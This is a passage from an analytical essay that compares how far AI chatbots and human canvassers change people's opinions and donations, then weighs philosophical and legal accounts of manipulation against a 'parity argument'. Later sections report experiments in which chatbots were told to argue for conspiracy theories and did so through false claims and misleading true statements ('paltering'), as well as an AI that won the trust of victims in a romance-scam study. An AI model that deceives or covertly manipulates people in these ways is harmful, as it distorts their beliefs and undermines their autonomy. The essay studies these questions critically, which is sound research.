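In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations, which cost participants money, unlike a change in a rating. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, people chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with an AI about an unrelated topic. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

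Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is fairly precise (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The estimate that Claude was more than three times as effective is less precise, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Claude's lead came mostly from people giving larger amounts. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers.

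The researchers told Claude to explain what an individual donation achieves, a strategy that had worked before. They chose this over the dense information that had worked for policy opinions, because earlier research had found such information less effective at getting people to act. The experiment therefore compares an AI using a tested strategy with canvassers drawing on their fundraising experience. Some of Claude's lead may come from the strategy, which the canvassers could perhaps have used too.

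Afterwards, people rated Claude above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how the conversation had encouraged them to give, such as whether it had helped them plan to donate. They also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such uniformly high ratings may partly reflect a general good impression, so they are weak evidence of what worked. But they do weaken the argument that the canvassers built a better rapport that didn't show up in donations.

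Deciding what to do with an unexpected pound is very different from signing up on a doorstep for a monthly payment. AppcoUK raised an average of about £36 per donor in its seven years of fundraising for the charity, and a strategy that raises an extra 15 pence might not raise an extra £15.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among 2,782 people who had discussed policies, most of the effect had gone:

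| Average shift compared with the control group | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The AI was still more persuasive than the humans, but its lead fell from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4). The human persuaders' effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers didn't preregister this follow-up, but they used the same statistical models as before.

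Teng and colleagues suggested that influence from AI may last longer than influence from people, but their study had no human persuaders. This follow-up compared both, using the same task and the same kind of audience. The AI kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%, which is consistent with that suggestion. But the intervals are too wide to show whether AI influence lasts longer, since either the AI or the humans could have kept as much as a quarter of their effect. The AI's effect may have been larger at the end mainly because it was larger at the start.

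Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster than the human persuaders' effect, though they had some reason to expect it would. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner, and someone facing 300 words at a time may have little opportunity to think of objections. The lasting effect makes it less likely that people were telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, because few would keep that up for ten months.

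The effect on donations didn't last as well. About four and a half months after their conversation, people received another £1 to keep or give away, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either Claude or the canvassers.

These numbers make it harder to attribute a lasting change in public opinion to a single conversation. In the imagined survey, support for assisted dying was ten points higher among heavy users of chatbots. If a deliberate attempt at persuasion leaves a shift of less than two points after several months, one attempt would not explain that difference. Repeated conversations might, but only if their effects add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test. People might instead become harder to persuade with practice, as they did in the quiz.

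### Which human, at what speed and when

Using these experiments to judge a shift requires estimating how much of it a human would have produced. Dividing the shift produced by human persuaders by the shift produced by the AI gives a rough estimate, but in the data from Hackenburg and colleagues this estimate varies widely depending on the comparison.

| Human persuaders | What the researchers measured | Human shift as a share of the AI's |
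|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | Attitudes, right afterwards | About 40% |
| Professional canvassers | Attitudes, right afterwards | About 54% |
| Elite debaters | Attitudes, right afterwards | About two-thirds |
| Coached debaters, against the restricted AI | Attitudes, right afterwards | About 100% |
| Professional canvassers | Donations, right afterwards | About 31% |
| All human persuaders | Attitudes, 5 to 10 months later | About 20%, very uncertain |

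The fourth row gives limited support to a defender of AI persuasion because it compares human experts with a restricted AI that few people will ever meet. Companies don't usually make their chatbots wait a minute and a half before sending 55 words. The comparison helps explain why the ordinary AI wins, and it would be relevant to a proposal to slow chatbots down. But it doesn't show that Maria would have reached the same view if she had talked to a debater instead of the chatbot.

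The debaters may also be the wrong comparison for Maria's case, since almost nobody gets to discuss assisted dying with a world-class debater. Laypeople are a more realistic standard, but the laypeople in these experiments were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Maria's colleagues and relatives might do much better than strangers because she knows and trusts them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that relationships can make messages unusually effective, and that the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows.

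People also speak faster than they type, at perhaps 150 words a minute, which is over four times the rate at which the debaters wrote. A canvasser on a doorstep could make many more claims in 14 minutes than she could by typing, and she could respond to the look on someone's face. An AI that talks aloud would lose some of its advantage, since listeners can't skim speech as they can text. These differences might shrink the AI's lead considerably, but none of the four experiments used speech. Hackenburg and colleagues are cautious about expecting much from speech, because other recent studies found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text and that attentive listening in video conversations added nothing.

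Even in text, human persuaders can deliver more information. A leaflet can hold far more than 54 words, and a campaigner can paste in an answer someone else prepared. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing while they waited for a reply. These rules made the comparison cleaner but may have slowed the humans more than a real campaign would. Campaigners with a good library of prepared answers might come closer to the AI. The AI would probably still be better at fitting a long answer to an objection it had just received. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that the AI gained a further advantage when it had personal data about the other person.

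All the participants were also paid volunteers. The AI's lead held in their first conversation and in 45 of 49 subgroups, so it doesn't seem to depend on one kind of participant. But outside a paid study, few people would spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a stranger or a machine that was trying to change their mind. Many would leave after the first reply. They would have received nearly 300 words from the AI or 54 from the debater, although the length of the AI's reply might be why they left.

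## What makes influence legitimate, whoever exerts it

The parity argument is that AI should be judged by the standard of legitimate human persuasion, but experiments on how much canvassers and chatbots change people's minds can't show what that standard is. Philosophers have mostly asked what makes some influence manipulative, rather than what makes influence legitimate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), last revised in March 2026, opens with a hypothetical case in which Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with honest reasons. He might then exaggerate, nag her, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. People commonly call all of these tactics manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

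### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

One account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine, because a hidden message would make someone buy a drink without thinking about it. But if the definition is taken literally, nothing Irving does counts as manipulation, since Tonya still thinks about her decision.

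A looser version treats as manipulative any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons. A smoker who already knows the risks learns nothing from graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, yet few people would call the pictures manipulative. Moral persuasion often works similarly, as when someone asks a bully to imagine being the victim. If all such appeals were manipulative, hardly anyone could change another person's values legitimately.

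Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose a version that avoids this problem. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers a chatbot with secret instructions, like the one that lost about half its effect when people learned its aim and method. A teenager nagging his parents for a new phone isn't manipulating them by this definition, because they know what he is doing.

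Some influence of this kind is unavoidable. A surgeon has to give an operation's 90% survival rate or its 10% fatality rate, or at least mention one of them first, and some evidence suggests that patients are more willing to have the operation if they hear about survival. A chatbot summarising a debate also has to put something first. But choosing the order deliberately can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded train who is bound to bump into people. That doesn't entitle him to bump a rival job candidate out of the door just before it closes.

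The **trickery** account defines manipulation as tricking someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. Iago is a clear case because he fills Othello with false beliefs and groundless jealousy.

A sincere persuader who is wrong is harder to judge. Suppose a campaigner wins over Maria, the nurse, with an inflated figure for how many dying patients suffer uncontrolled pain, and he believes the figure himself. Some philosophers think a manipulator must regard the belief he induces as faulty, which would mean the campaigner did not manipulate Maria. Others think the belief only has to be faulty, so he may have manipulated her without realising it.

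It is disputed whether chatbots believe or intend anything. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds the trickery account helpful when people deliberately use AI to manipulate others, but less helpful when the manipulation emerges from the system without anyone intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different content and notifications, keeps whatever wins a candidate the most votes, and might settle on guilt trips that no human chose.

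Michael Klenk offers a position between saying that manipulation requires no intention and saying that the algorithm isn't manipulating anyone. He thinks manipulators disregard whether their method shows people any reason to think or act as the manipulator wants. A company that rewards its chatbot for changing minds, but never checks how it does so, seems to show this disregard.

Nagging and emotional blackmail needn't involve trickery, but they fit the account of manipulation as **pressure** that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear he'll be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced she should take it, but she agrees for the sake of their relationship. She could have refused, though refusing would have been awkward.

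A hard case for this account is someone who keeps offering good arguments after being asked to stop. He is pressuring his listener, but it seems odd to call this manipulation. A chatbot could keep arguing like this indefinitely, although closing a chat window is easier than ending a conversation with a parent. The account also doesn't cover Iago, who relies more on deception than on pressure. But most of its defenders claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

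Several philosophers therefore say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. This covers most cases but doesn't explain why two such different things are both called manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practice it is often more useful to identify the feature people are complaining about and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. This works well for comparing persuaders, because most of these features don't depend on who is doing the persuading. For example, a false statistic misleads Maria just as much whether it comes from a canvasser or a chatbot.

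Even clear manipulation isn't always wrong overall. Most people would forgive an interrogator who manipulated a terrorist into revealing where a bomb was. Many philosophers would call such manipulation **pro tanto** wrong, meaning there is a moral reason against it that other reasons can outweigh. Manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits its target. A friend who manipulates Tonya into staying away from an abusive partner may be justified, but it would be better to help her honestly.

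### How a good argument can wrong someone

In a 2024 article on online persuasion, Mitchell and Douglas argue that persuaders can wrong people even when they use only good arguments and leave their listeners free to make up their own minds. They set out four conditions that together suffice for rational persuasion, and they intend these to pick out only uncontroversial cases. They then identify what makes manipulation and paternalism wrong, and find some of the same features in cases that meet all four conditions. They conclude that rational persuasion can be pro tanto wrong, and that online settings make the wrongful kind more likely. Their conclusion allows that most online persuasion may be fine overall.

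Which good reasons persuade someone can also depend on things that have little to do with their quality, such as the order in which the person hears them. Suppose Maria hears strong arguments for and against assisted dying, can't tell which are stronger, and sides with whichever she heard first. Someone who controls the order could then control her conclusion without making a false claim or a weak argument.

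*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) considers a persuader who leaves facts out. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him wary of her position, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion from them.

Breakey calls this **rational manipulation**, which has five conditions:

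- The persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim.
- She believes the claim is true and justified.
- She knows of something true that the other person might count as important evidence against it.
- She deliberately leaves this out because she fears it would mislead him.
- He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

Bob has several grounds for complaint. He agreed to a discussion, but presumably not to one in which Anna left out facts. Her tactic also works only while he doesn't know about it. She has replaced his judgment of the evidence with her own, so any decision he bases on his new belief is less fully his. The belief is also fragile, because he may later come across the missing facts and stop trusting her. And Anna might be wrong about abortion, in which case Bob has lost the chance to correct her view and his own.

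Bob has no reason to look for something he doesn't know is missing, so Anna can't defend herself by saying that he is free to do his own research. Breakey allows that the importance of Bob believing the truth might justify her in a rare emergency, but not in ordinary life.

The last condition explains why the same one-sided speech can be acceptable from one speaker and not from another. People expect a lawyer or a salesperson to leave out the other side. Expectations are less clear when a doctor recommends a treatment, or when a friend who sells cars helps someone choose one. A chatbot is probably more like the friend, so if a campaign has secretly instructed it to argue for one side, its users have little reason to expect omissions. The sincerity condition may fail, because perhaps nobody involved believes the claim. That would put the chatbot's argument outside Breakey's definition, but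 he says such arguments can be wrong for the same reasons.

Breakey also allows a persuader with little time to present only the points she considers most important, as long as she isn't trying to hide the rest. This excuse is fairly convincing for a canvasser who types slowly, but much less so for a chatbot like the unrestricted AI tested by Hackenburg and colleagues. That AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, so it had room to include one that helped the other side.

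Making so many claims causes a different problem, even if all of them are true and none are missing. On Breakey's view, thinking for oneself includes asking whether a speaker deserves trust and whether what they say makes sense. Maria can't check so many claims, so she mostly has to decide whether to trust the chatbot. That is fine in itself, since people rely on doctors and encyclopedias all the time, but she may think she weighed the evidence herself when she took the chatbot's word for it. A persuader who makes more claims than a listener can check therefore needs a good record of accuracy, and the listener needs a chance to check the important claims before acting on them.

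### A convert, a student and a recruit to a cult

Changes in values are harder to judge than changes in belief, because people whose values change also change the standard they judge by. A woman who converts to a religion may be glad she did, while her earlier self would have been appalled. Relying on either of them to say whether the change was good seems to assume the answer.

Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) concentrates on how a change in values came about. Ammann argues that people's values do change, since otherwise children would already have all the values they will hold as adults. She also argues that some of these changes are legitimate and others illegitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to cause both. She distinguishes a change in values from forced behaviour, because someone who obeys a gunman still has the values he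 had before.

In Ammann's main example, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. They end up with the same value, so any difference in legitimacy must come from how they got there. Ammann thinks legitimacy depends mainly on **self-determination**, meaning how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or reverse it. A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after an algorithm keeps recommending videos about it. Ammann finds this case ambiguous because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't go looking for jazz either.

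Her standard gives the right result for the cult recruit. He may have gone to the first meeting freely, as Elsa may have done, but the cult then wore down his ability to leave or reconsider. Likewise, freely starting a conversation with a chatbot doesn't make everything that follows legitimate.

A university student who takes an ethics course and becomes a vegetarian also seems to fit. She chose the course, and she could argue with the lecturer or drop out. But if the lecturer secretly left out every good argument for eating meat, she had less control than she thought. Self-determination therefore depends partly on the honesty Breakey asks for. A six-year-old is a harder case. He didn't choose to go to school and can't leave, yet few people object when his teachers encourage him to be kind. Perhaps this is legitimate because a good education leaves him better able to question his values later.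 Ammann regards her account as a starting point and plans to test it on parenting and education.

The convert is the hardest case. Suppose a man has an overwhelming religious experience at his brother's funeral. He didn't seek it and couldn't have stopped it, so he had less control than Finley did. But it would be strange to call his new faith illegitimate when nobody had tried to influence him. This suggests that losing control matters mainly when somebody else has taken it, or has at least built the system that did. People can also give up control on purpose, as when a woman with an addiction checks into a clinic because she won't be able to leave for a month.

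The standard would also forbid some changes that seem good, such as pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, unless people had some way to back out. Ammann thinks that preventing legitimate changes can also be harmful, so an AI that kept everyone's values exactly as they are would not be a safe solution.

### What an informed person would accept

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) proposes a test based on results. He asks what people would think under **semi-ideal conditions**, in which they have seen all the relevant information available to humanity and have had enough time to think it over. The conditions are only semi-ideal because people may still reason badly or draw the wrong conclusions. In principle, researchers could put people in roughly these conditions and see what they think.

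On this definition, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and manipulative if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse. It doesn't matter what the AI intended or whether it said anything false.

Suppose Maria thinks there is a 60% chance that a proposed law would protect vulnerable patients, but would say 70% with full information and time. A chatbot that moves her to 65% has brought her closer to that estimate. One that moves her to 50% or 95% has deceived her, because she is now further from 70% than she was. An AI can therefore deceive people even when it argues for the right side, by making them too sure of it.

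Tarsney doesn't use truth as the standard because that standard could excuse an AI for misleading people for their own good. For example, the AI might hide a vaccine's real side effects so that people would correctly believe vaccines are generally safe. Someone, probably the AI's developers or a regulator, would also have to decide which beliefs and values it should promote.

Tarsney also argues for holding AI to a stricter standard than people. People tolerate mild deception from one another, such as a lawyer professing confidence in a weak case, because listeners know to discount it and nobody is clever enough to get very far with subtle deception. AI may change this by producing persuasive content in far greater quantity, and perhaps of higher quality, than people can. People may also trust it too much. Tarsney says he relies so blindly on navigation apps that they could easily send him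 past particular billboards. He adds reasons from earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, including that AI has a weaker claim than people to a right to lie and may be cheaper to monitor.

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support the concern about quantity more than the concern about quality, since the AI was no more persuasive than coached debaters when it wrote at their length and speed. Much of the argument for a stricter standard for AI would also apply to a television network or a well-funded campaign, which can reach millions of people who have no comparable means of answering back. The argument may therefore justify a stricter standard for any powerful persuader.

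The test considers only results, so methods that seem wrong can pass it. Suppose Anna hid the awkward facts from Bob, but he would have agreed with her anyway if he had seen all the evidence and had time to think. She didn't deceive him in Tarsney's sense, but Breakey would still say she wronged him. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) also treats deception as a harm in the process of persuasion, because it bypasses a person's rational decision-making. Tarsney deliberately focused on results, pointing out that people can also reach wise beliefs by intuition or by trusting a reliable source. That is a fair objection to always requiring deliberation, but it doesn't address Bob's complaint that Anna edited his evidence.

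The test is also hard to apply to changes in values. Suppose a chatbot leads Maria to care more about patients' freedom to choose and less about preserving life. With full information, she might endorse her new view of assisted dying because of her new values, while her earlier self might reject it with the same information. More information won't settle which self should decide. Ammann's questions about control seem more useful for changes like this.

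Tarsney admits that testing AI systems this way isn't realistic at scale. Researchers would have to compare people's views before they hear from the AI, after they hear from it and under semi-ideal conditions, across many topics. This would take thousands of hours for a single model, and campaigns can cheaply make their own versions of models. He suggests training other AI systems to add missing context to AI-written statements, and requiring AI-written content to identify the exact model, the prompt and the full original output. Maria would then have been able to see in the prompt that a campaign had instructed her chatbot to win her over.

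### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI. The ban covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

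The law combines parts of several of the philosophical accounts. It covers subliminal techniques, which bypass reason, and deceptive ones, which are trickery. A distorting effect is enough, so regulators needn't prove that the developer intended it. The law also compares people's decisions with what they would have decided without the technique, rather than with what a human could have persuaded them to decide. But it is narrower than most of the accounts because it requires significant harm, whereas philosophers generally accept that manipulation can wrong people without harming them.

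The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in the same month, though they are not legally binding. They describe manipulation as mostly covert, often exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses in ways that undermine people's autonomy. Lawful persuasion, by contrast, is open about the AI system's objectives, gives people relevant and accurate information, and lets them evaluate it and choose freely. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason, so an honest picture of a smoker's lungs would not be manipulative merely because it frightens people.

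A chatbot that hides a campaign's instructions from Maria doesn't fit that description of persuasion, even if everything it tells her is true. But the ban probably wouldn't apply to it, because someone would have to show that Maria's change of opinion about assisted dying led her to a decision that caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm.

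## Does "a human could have done it" make a shift legitimate?

The parity argument, unlike the EU's ban, depends on what a human persuader would have achieved. Applied to Maria, the nurse, it holds that a hospice volunteer would also have persuaded her to support assisted dying, and that nobody would have objected to the volunteer. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. AI content caused the shift.
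2. The same shift would have occurred through a matched human channel.
3. Through that channel, the shift would have been legitimate.
4. Two routes to a shift that differ only in their source are equally legitimate.
5. So the shift is legitimate.

The conclusion follows only if "matched" in premise 2 means that the human and AI routes are the same except for their source, because premise 4 doesn't cover routes that differ in other ways. A study in which a volunteer and a chatbot each move people by ten points doesn't show that the routes are matched in this sense.

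### The case for parity

Suppose two nurses read the same honest paragraph about assisted dying and both change their minds. A doctor wrote one nurse's copy, and a chatbot independently produced the other, word for word. Anyone who calls the first change legitimate and the second a loss of control has to explain why the author matters, because saying that a machine wrote the second copy only restates the difference.

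People's reluctance to treat AI and human persuaders alike may be partly prejudice. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) cites research showing that people resist algorithmic judgment on moral matters and on questions tied to their identity, and that they largely regard AI in campaign outreach as breaking a norm. Some of that resistance may be wise, but some may be no more justified than distrusting someone for a foreign accent. Such prejudice presumably doesn't wrong the chatbot, but it hurts people who ignore good advice because of where it came from.

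The philosopher Neil Levy defends a more general principle in his 2007 book *Neuroethics*. His parity principle holds that the means of intervening in a mind makes no moral difference in itself, and that what matters is how the intervention affects the person. Levy was thinking of drugs and brain stimulation, which many people find more troubling than older ways of changing minds. *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* (2007), an article by Levy, argues that the question is which interventions to allow and under what conditions, not whether to allow any.

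According to the extended mind thesis, a mind can include things outside the skull. In the best-known example, by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man named Otto, who has a memory impairment, uses a notebook to look up what a woman named Inga remembers. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, tearing out a page alters his mind.

Danaher's *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement* sets out two versions of Levy's principle. Under the strong version, which relies on the extended mind thesis, altering the things people think with is, other things being equal, ethically on a par with altering their brains. Under the weak version, reasons for objecting to a change in someone's brain also count against a change in their surroundings, but only as far as those reasons apply there. In *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle*, DeMarco and Ford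 (2014) reject the strong version and substantially revise the weak one.

Something like the weak version seems right for persuaders. If flattering a lonely person into agreement is wrong when a chatbot does it, the same reasons should count against a canvasser who does it. But this doesn't particularly favour AI. Danaher points out that Levy uses parity to make people both more accepting of changes to the brain and more worried about changes to the environment. Someone could likewise use parity to condemn the canvasser instead of excusing the chatbot.

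The legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel rejected Levy's principle in a 2014 article. They proposed that the law recognise a right to mental self-determination (Douglas and Forsberg 2021). In Levy's summary of their objection, direct interventions bypass people's psychological capacities, so people have less control over the results, and the results reflect less of who they are. Levy replies that influence can destroy control even when it works through those capacities, and that some direct interventions are harmless. He adds that indirect influence currently threatens people's autonomy far more often than direct interventions do.

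Bublitz defined indirect interventions more precisely in an exchange with Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*. On his definition, an intervention is indirect if it reaches people through their senses. A canvasser and a chatbot both persuade with words that people read or hear, so both use indirect interventions, and this objection to Levy gives no reason to treat them differently.

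However, Bublitz thinks the difference between direct and indirect interventions matters because people usually have more control over what comes through the senses. Control can also differ between two purely verbal conversations. He describes a film about refugees that changes many viewers' opinions on immigration, and notes that people don't fully control their emotional reactions to a heartbreaking story. So for the parity argument to work, the human and AI cases would have to match in how much control Maria had, as well as in their use of words.

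### Which human, and instead of what?

Outside an experiment, premise 1 can be hard to establish. Sharma and colleagues count a distortion of someone's values only if it is attributable to the AI's influence in the conversation, and exclude confusion that comes from therapy, a religious community or other people. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to Maria if she talked to the chatbot in the same week that a patient begged her for help to die.

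Premises 1 and 2 are compatible, because the chatbot can have caused Maria's change of mind in March even if a volunteer would have caused it in June. They may seem to conflict because it seems hard to blame the chatbot for something that would have happened anyway.

Premise 2 is that the shift would have occurred, so only one of the four comparisons, the channel comparison, tests it fully. Someone who cites a tie between AI and human persuaders to support premise 2 still has to show that a human would have talked to Maria at all.

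"A human could have done it" is an even weaker test, because hardly any shift would fail it. A charming enough friend could probably have led Maria to believe all sorts of things within a year.

The comparison is also harder to apply when a human would have produced only part of the shift. Suppose Maria's support for assisted dying starts at 42 on a scale of 0 to 100. The chatbot moves her to 54, and the volunteer would have moved her to 49. If she votes for assisted dying whenever her support is above 50, the chatbot changed her vote and the volunteer would not have. A defender might count seven of the twelve points as legitimate because a human could have produced them, but the vote can't be divided that way.

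*Constructive Alignment* (2026) avoids all-or-nothing matching by measuring how far an AI system pushes someone's preferences from a baseline, meaning how they would otherwise have developed. It acknowledges that the right baseline depends on the person's culture and stage of development. For Maria, the baseline might be no persuasion at all, the usual talk in the staff room, or a well-funded human campaign. The chatbot will look much worse compared with no persuasion than with a well-funded campaign. Better data can show how Maria's preferences would have developed in each case, but choosing a baseline is partly a moral decision.

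### Propaganda and fraud pass too

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites research in which AI-written propaganda was about as persuasive as existing human propaganda. Comparing the texts would therefore support premise 2, but the AI's text would still be propaganda. In *Captive Minds*, Margalit and Sharon argue that liberal philosophers have concentrated on coercion and overlooked manipulation, which also undermines freedom. If they are right, much of ordinary human politics is a poor standard for legitimate persuasion.

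People also commit fraud without AI. In romance-baiting, scammers build an emotional relationship with a victim before drawing them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports that these scams currently depend on trafficked or coerced workers who each manage dozens of conversations. It also describes a seven-day experiment in which participants didn't know that one of their partners was an AI. They trusted the AI more than the human operator and complied with its requests 46% of the time, against 18% for the human. If the AI had been less capable and only matched the human's 18%, using it to rob people would have been just as wrong.

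*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the size of a shift is a poor guide to its legitimacy. It reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then chatted with a model that argued either for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Later experiments used ordinary models, and all but one set of instructions allowed the model to lie.

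| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first experiment, the effects of debunking and promoting the theory differed by only 1.5 points, with an interval from 1.0 point in favour of debunking to 4.0 points in favour of promoting. Yet an automated fact-check rated about 91% of the theories as false. The chatbots that could lie had no consistent advantage when they argued for the truth, though debunking produced more of the very large changes. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promoting.

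Costello and colleagues had no human persuaders, so their experiments can't show that a human would have done the same. But if a podcaster also moved people 13.6 points toward believing the moon landing was faked, the AI would satisfy premise 2, and neither would have changed anyone's beliefs legitimately.

Requiring honesty reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the share of false claims it made while promoting theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Part of the smaller effect came from the model refusing to promote the theory in about 15% of those conversations, often arguing against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it still raised belief, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello and colleagues call this **paltering**, which means misleading people with true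 statements. Anna did something similar when she kept awkward facts from Bob, and many human persuaders palter too.

Unlike the models in the table, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. So the developer's choices made a large difference to whether the chatbot would mislead people, and a comparison with humans wouldn't reveal that difference.

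Another test, whether a shift lasts after false claims are corrected, did separate the good shifts from the bad ones. After the conversations, participants learned about any deception, and the AI corrected the false claims in another conversation. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19.2 points among people who had heard the case for the theory, leaving them 5.8 points below where they had started. In the fourth experiment, the effect of debunking lasted after the corrections. People may have fallen below their starting point because they overreacted to learning that they had been fooled, and the correction was itself AI persuasion. Even so, whether a shift lasts after correction seems more relevant to its legitimacy than whether a podcaster could have produced it.

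Participants' opinions of the chatbot were less useful. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory, but across all four, their overall ratings favoured the debunking chatbot.

A defender can reply that premise 3 rules out propaganda and fraud. The parity argument excuses an AI only if the human route would have been legitimate, and the podcaster's wasn't. That is correct, but it means that most of the moral judgment is made in premise 3. To know that the hospice volunteer would have persuaded Maria legitimately, someone needs a standard, such as honesty about the evidence and freedom to walk away. They could then apply that standard to the chatbot without comparing it to the volunteer.

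Human practice can still help where the standard is vague. People have long argued about how sad a photograph a charity may use in an appeal, and most accept some emotional pressure. If a chatbot writes the same kind of appeal, that experience is a reasonable guide. But this analogy depends on how similar the appeals are, not on whether they raise the same amount of money.

### The pill and the thief

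Suppose someone slips a pill into Maria's coffee that makes her believe assisted dying should be legal. She ends up with the same belief, held just as firmly, as if a good argument had convinced her. The argument would have been a legitimate way to change her mind, but the pill wasn't.

If the argument had persuaded Maria, she could explain her view to a colleague, and she might drop it if she learned that one of the facts was wrong. The pill gives her the belief without the reasons, so learning that the facts are wrong may not affect it. Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), argues that people have a right against some influences that change their mental states through processes insensitive to the relevant reasons. He thinks this right covers drugs and some psychological methods, such as subliminal images and the conditioning used by loot boxes in computer games.

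The defender can correctly reply that a pill and an argument differ in more than their source, so premise 4 doesn't apply to them. But equal shifts in an experiment don't rule out such differences. If "matched" means that the routes are alike in every way that matters except their source, premise 4 is plausible, but hardly any experiment supports premise 2. If it means only that the shifts are the same size, experiments can support premise 2, but premise 4 no longer covers the case, as the pill shows. The parity argument seems convincing largely because people can easily switch between these meanings without noticing.

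Levy's principle doesn't support the looser meaning. He thinks an intervention should be judged by how it affects the person, and a pill that leaves Maria unable to explain or revise her belief affects her differently from an argument. If a more sophisticated pill also gave her the reasons for the belief and a normal readiness to reconsider them, Levy could plausibly say that the mechanism no longer matters.

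Focquaert and Schermer would probably remain wary of such a pill. They think abrupt or concealed changes are more likely to interfere with a person's reflection, even if a slower process like therapy would have the same results. Bublitz objects that people can also reflect on a drug's effects afterwards and stop taking it. If Maria chose to take the sophisticated pill knowing what it did, it is hard to say what would be wrong with it. But if someone put it in her coffee, she would still have a complaint, because they made a decision about her mind that was hers to make.

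A chatbot that argues resembles the pill much less than a drug does, because it gives reasons. But people can accept a claim because it sounds like a fact, without being able to tell whether it is one. Costello and colleagues think this is why false claims were so persuasive in their experiments. Human persuaders may benefit in the same way, and Bai and colleagues suggested that equally persuasive AI and human messages might persuade people in different ways. We can't tell from an equal shift how either one persuaded people.

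Two shifts can also be equal on one measure and unequal on another. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants wrote a mock social media post and reported how likely they were to share it. Debunking reduced the share who would publicly post something supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promoting the theory raised that share by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model, even though all models except GPT-5.2 changed private beliefs by broadly similar amounts in either direction.

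The same problem comes up in politics. Danaher imagines legislators wearing bracelets that give them electric shocks until they vote the morally right way. Someone who thinks legitimacy depends only on outcomes should accept the bracelets, since the country gets the law it ought to have. Danaher thinks a legitimate process must also let people understand and take part in the decision. On his view, two routes to the same outcome may not be equally legitimate.

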